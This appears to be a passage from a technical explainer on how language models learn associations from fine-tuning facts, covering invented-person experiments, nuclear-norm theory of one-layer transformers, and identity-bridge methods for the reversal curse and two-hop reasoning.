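The documents about Acaciawl linked owls with acacia trees, and the models then expressed preferences for both, although nothing outside those documents connects the two. Huang and colleagues studied how models learn such links from facts about invented people. They argue that a model's true and false inferences from new facts can both come from associating properties that occurred together in training.

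### Rules with four examples each

Huang and colleagues took 100 fictitious names from the study by Feng and colleagues and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city, such as Tokyo. The training data included everyone's city but the language of only four people per group. They tested whether a model that had learned that one person in Tokyo speaks Japanese would infer that another person living there does too.

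Other versions kept this design but changed the properties. One matched each city with a wrong language, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. Three others paired properties with no causal connection, such as country of birth and programming language. After training on several people who were born in Brazil and code in Assembly, for example, the model had to predict which programming language another person born in Brazil uses.

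Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers (five cities and five languages in the first version) by the probability the model gave each one. They then recorded the position of the answer that fitted the group, counting from zero. A random ranking would give an average position of 4.5. If the model had learned only that the answer must be a language, the average would be 2.0.

| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
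|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models were nearly perfect on real cities and languages. On the made-up pairings, 17 of the 20 scores were better (lower) than 2.0, though some only slightly. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test score, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. This selection can't explain scores as low as 0.15, so at least some of the models clearly learned a false rule from four examples per group.

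A similar effect appeared with 500 real people from PopQA, a set of factual questions, after the researchers randomly matched ten birthplaces with ten sports. Guessing among the sports would give an average score of 4.5, and the models scored lower, between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama's score of 2.29 is weak evidence of the effect because its standard error was 4.26.

### Whether the false inference is a mistake

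The results for true and false rules are hard to compare directly because the models had already learned to associate Tokyo with Japanese in pretraining. They could have inferred the language from the city without using the 20 examples, as OLMo did for John Doe. For the made-up pairings, they could learn the rule only from the examples. The near-perfect scores on real languages are therefore weak evidence that one mechanism produced both results. Training on the cities alone, with no languages, would show how much the examples contributed.

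The false inferences, which Huang and colleagues call hallucinations, are reasonable given the training data. Suppose each person's programming language were chosen at random from five. The chance that four people in one group share a language would be (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. The chance that this happens in all five groups would be (1/125)⁵, or about 1 in 30 billion. Even a reader who was almost sure that birthplace doesn't determine programming language would suspect a rule in this dataset and expect the next Brazilian to use Assembly.

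The inference is wrong only as a claim about the world outside the dataset. That still matters to a developer who fine-tunes a model on incomplete personnel records, since the model may fill in missing entries with the values it saw for colleagues from the same country. But the experiment doesn't show that models ignore evidence against a rule, because every example followed the rule. Adding a few exceptions to each group would test whether they do.

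*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports a cruder kind of association, called priming, in which a model that learns a new fact can start applying it in unrelated contexts. Across 1,320 varied texts, the probability of a text's key word before training predicted how strong the priming would be. Changing the text or discarding some of the weight updates reduced unwanted priming by 50–95%, while the model still learned the new information.

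Priming alone couldn't produce the best scores for the made-up rules. If training made all five programming languages more probable for everyone, the average position would still be 2.0. To do better, a model had to connect each language with a country.

### Filling in a missing entry

To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer. If attention gives equal weight to the person *s* and the relation *r*, the score for an answer *a* is, apart from a constant factor,

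*W*(*a*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *r*).

The relation "speaks" can raise the scores of all the languages, so *W*(*a*, *s*) has to determine which language gets the highest score. In a real transformer, *W* is the product of two matrices. The value matrix determines what attention copies from a token, and the output matrix determines how the copied information affects the prediction. Theorists often merge the two and train *W* directly, as Zhu and colleagues did, because the merged matrix can represent the same functions.

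Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups, with one complete example per group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices could supply the missing properties.

The versions differ in which solution gradient descent tends to reach when many fit the data. Huang and colleagues compare the solutions that score the correct answer at least 1 higher than every wrong answer on the training questions. Among these, long training with a merged matrix tends toward the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in perpendicular directions. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one pattern has only one singular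 value above zero.

A small example shows the difference. Ann and Ben both live in Tokyo, and Ann speaks Japanese. Ben's language is missing.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks Japanese | 1 | *x* |

A 2-by-2 matrix has two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, and their product is the size of the determinant. The nuclear norm is therefore

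σ₁ + σ₂ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂) = √(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|).

| Value of *x* | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0, which leaves Ben without a language, while the nuclear norm is smallest when the entry is 1, which gives him the same language as Ann.

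With separate matrices, each person and each answer has its own vector, and each entry of *W* is the dot product of a person's vector and an answer's vector. The nuclear norm of *W* is half the smallest possible sum of these vectors' squared lengths. If *x* is 1, all four vectors can be the single number 1, so half the sum is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. If *x* is 0, Ben's vector must be perpendicular to the one for Japanese but not to the one for Tokyo. This requires longer vectors, and half the sum is then at least 2.24.

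The training steps have the same effect. Training on Ann's two facts pulls the vectors for Tokyo and Japanese toward hers, which makes those two vectors more alike. Training on "Ben lives in Tokyo" then moves Ben's vector toward the one for Tokyo, and therefore toward the one for Japanese. In a merged matrix, the same sentence raises only the entry for Ben and Tokyo and leaves Ben's scores for all the languages tied, much as a training step on the four-item table of scores raised only one cell.

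Huang and colleagues also calculated how strong the inference should be. If each group has *m* people with both properties and *n* with only the first, the correct answer for the incomplete people leads every wrong answer by at least

min(√(*m*/*n*), 1).

The lead is above zero whenever a group has at least one complete example, and it is at least 0.5 with 4 complete and 16 incomplete people. With a merged matrix, the languages tie exactly. The calculation doesn't depend on what the properties mean, so it predicts false rules as readily as true ones.

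The theory describes an idealized model after very long training. For separate matrices, Huang and colleagues prove only that training tends toward a point where small changes give no improvement, and they conjecture that this point has the smallest nuclear norm. The theory also doesn't explain why scores on the made-up pairings ranged from 0.15 to 4.55 across the five models, since all five keep the two matrices separate.

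Even so, the result affects the compressor account. Several earlier failures to generalize were compatible with compression because the model had ample capacity to memorize. The one-layer model also had enough capacity, yet it generalized. Evidently, the way training adjusts the weights can produce a preference for reusing patterns even when capacity is not scarce.

### The reverse fact as a missing entry

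Ma and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to explain why training fills in missing entries but not the reverse of a fact. Suppose Alice's husband is Bob. The columns below show the name in the question, and the rows show the answer.

| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | *x* |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |

The 1 represents the forward fact, and *x* represents the reverse fact. The nuclear norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* is 0, so minimizing the norm leaves the reverse fact unlearned. Ma and colleagues prove that with two or more couples, forward training leaves the model rating all the possible wives equally when the question is about Bob. GPT-3 likewise did not favor the correct celebrity over a random one.

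They then added an "identity bridge" of statements that connect each name with itself. "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" contain no information about the marriage, but they turn the two zeros into ones. The entries are now the same as in the example of Ann and Ben, so the nuclear norm is smallest when *x* is 1. The reverse direction is an additional entry, as in the masked models that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied, but here the model never has to predict Alice from Bob's name.

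This still leaves Alice and Bob tied at 1 as answers to a question about Bob. The relation has to break the tie, which depends on an assumption about how the model represents relations. Ma and colleagues set the vector for "wife" to the exact negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for "name" to zero. Training on questions about husbands makes "husband" favor Bob over Alice, even though Alice's name is in the question. Reversing the sign makes "wife" favor Alice over Bob. They prove that, under these assumptions, the correct reverse answer scores higher than every other name. A one-layer model trained on ten pairs learned to answer all the reverse questions.

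The result depends heavily on this assumption, which builds into the model from the start that one relation undoes the other. Ma and colleagues justify it by pointing to the regular steps between word vectors, such as the step from "man" to "king". In the solution that Huang and colleagues calculated for a small version of their task, the vectors for the two relations also pointed in opposite directions, although the researchers had not set them that way.

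### The same task in another form

Ma and colleagues also show that the repaired reversal task is equivalent to the kind of out-of-context reasoning that Huang and colleagues studied. This is their Proposition 3.5. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for Alice and Bob, and let *h*, *w* and *n* be the vectors for "husband", "wife" and "name". The proposition allows any vectors for the people, "husband" and "wife", but requires "name" to lie halfway between the two relations:

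*n* = (*h* + *w*)/2.

Now define a new subject with the vector *s* = *a* + (*h* − *w*)/2. The one-layer model simply adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, so

*s* + *n* = *a* + *h* and *s* + *w* = *a* + *n*.

Asking for the name of *s* is therefore the same as asking for Alice's husband, so the answer is Bob. Asking for the wife of *s* is the same as asking for Alice's name, so the answer is Alice. If "wife" is the negative of "husband", then *s* equals *a* + *h*, which stands for "Alice's husband".

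In this form, the training data include the facts that Alice's husband has the name Bob and the wife Alice, and that Bob has the name Bob. The model has to infer that Bob has the wife Alice. The shared name Bob corresponds to Tokyo, and the wife Alice corresponds to the Japanese language. Proposition 3.5 states that the two versions have the same test questions and lead to the same minimization problem.

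The equivalence depends on adding vectors, and large models' computations are not that simple. It also doesn't help with a symmetrical relation such as "spouse", where *h* and *w* are the same, so *n* would have to equal both. The model would then receive identical inputs for "Alice's spouse" and "Alice's name" but would have to give different answers.

### Which statements worked in a larger model

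Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with 100 randomly matched couples. The test question was "The wife of Bob is?"

| Training statements for each couple | Result on reverse questions |
|---|---|
| The husband of Alice is Bob. | About 0% correct |
| The husband of Alice is Bob. The name of Alice is Alice. The name of Bob is Bob. | The model never learned the reverse facts |
| The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six times). The wife of Alice's husband is Alice. The name of Bob is Bob. | About 50% correct |

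A similar test with parents and children also reached about 50%. But the version that worked didn't include "The name of Alice is Alice", the first example of an identity bridge in the paper's abstract. The model trained on that statement learned to copy instead, and answered that Bob's wife is Bob around 60% of the time. The successful version also copied the name almost every time after the first few training steps, but only about 10% of the time by step 200, after which copying slowly increased again.

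The sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't reveal the answer, because it doesn't identify Alice's husband. Someone who knew only that she had a husband could write it. Also, no training statement puts Bob's name before Alice's.

The statement does give the model practice at the reverse question, though. It trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked about the wife of "Alice's husband", and the repeated statement teaches the model to connect that phrase with Bob's name. If the model represents "Alice's husband" in much the same way as "Bob", it is training on the reverse fact in different words. The plain identity statements provide no such practice, and they failed. Ma and colleagues say they did not reverse the training data. They did not reverse the text, but the model may still have learned to predict the reverse fact from it.

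Leaving this statement out for some of the couples would be a useful control. If the model could still reverse the facts about those couples, it would have learned a general rule. The small matrix suggests it would fail, because without the identity entry for Alice, the nuclear norm is again smallest when *x* is 0. The method would then need a separate statement for every fact, and writing "Bob's wife is Alice" would be just as easy. Ma and colleagues also put all the statements about a couple in the same training batch, which ordinary pretraining wouldn't do.

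Other results fit the theory only in part. Weight decay favors a small nuclear norm, so it should help with reversal. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 and 55% at 0.30, but it fell to 33% at 0.45. The main result of 50% therefore depends on careful tuning. Name length mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token numbers as names and 10% with three-token names. Wang and Sun had found a similar pattern, and a theory that gives each person a single vector doesn't account for it.

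### Identity statements and two-hop questions

Other researchers first proposed identity bridges for two-hop questions. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that learns links from A to B and from B to C, then has to infer the link from A to C. It proves that the model succeeds when the training data also include identity examples and fails without them. The identity examples align the vectors for A and B, so whatever the model has learned about B also applies to A. Without them, the two vectors stay nearly perpendicular.

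This could help explain why models couldn't get from Russ to his spouse's birthplace but sometimes got from Nadia to the creator of Scala. Russ's spouse, Hay, was a new name, and the training data contained nothing like an identity statement about her. Pretraining may have provided something equivalent for Scala. But identity examples are necessary only in the simplified setting of the proof, since Wang, Yue and colleagues' small transformers learned to chain facts from two-hop examples alone. It is also unclear whether identity examples would be enough in a large model, because the plain identity statements failed to teach Llama to reverse facts.
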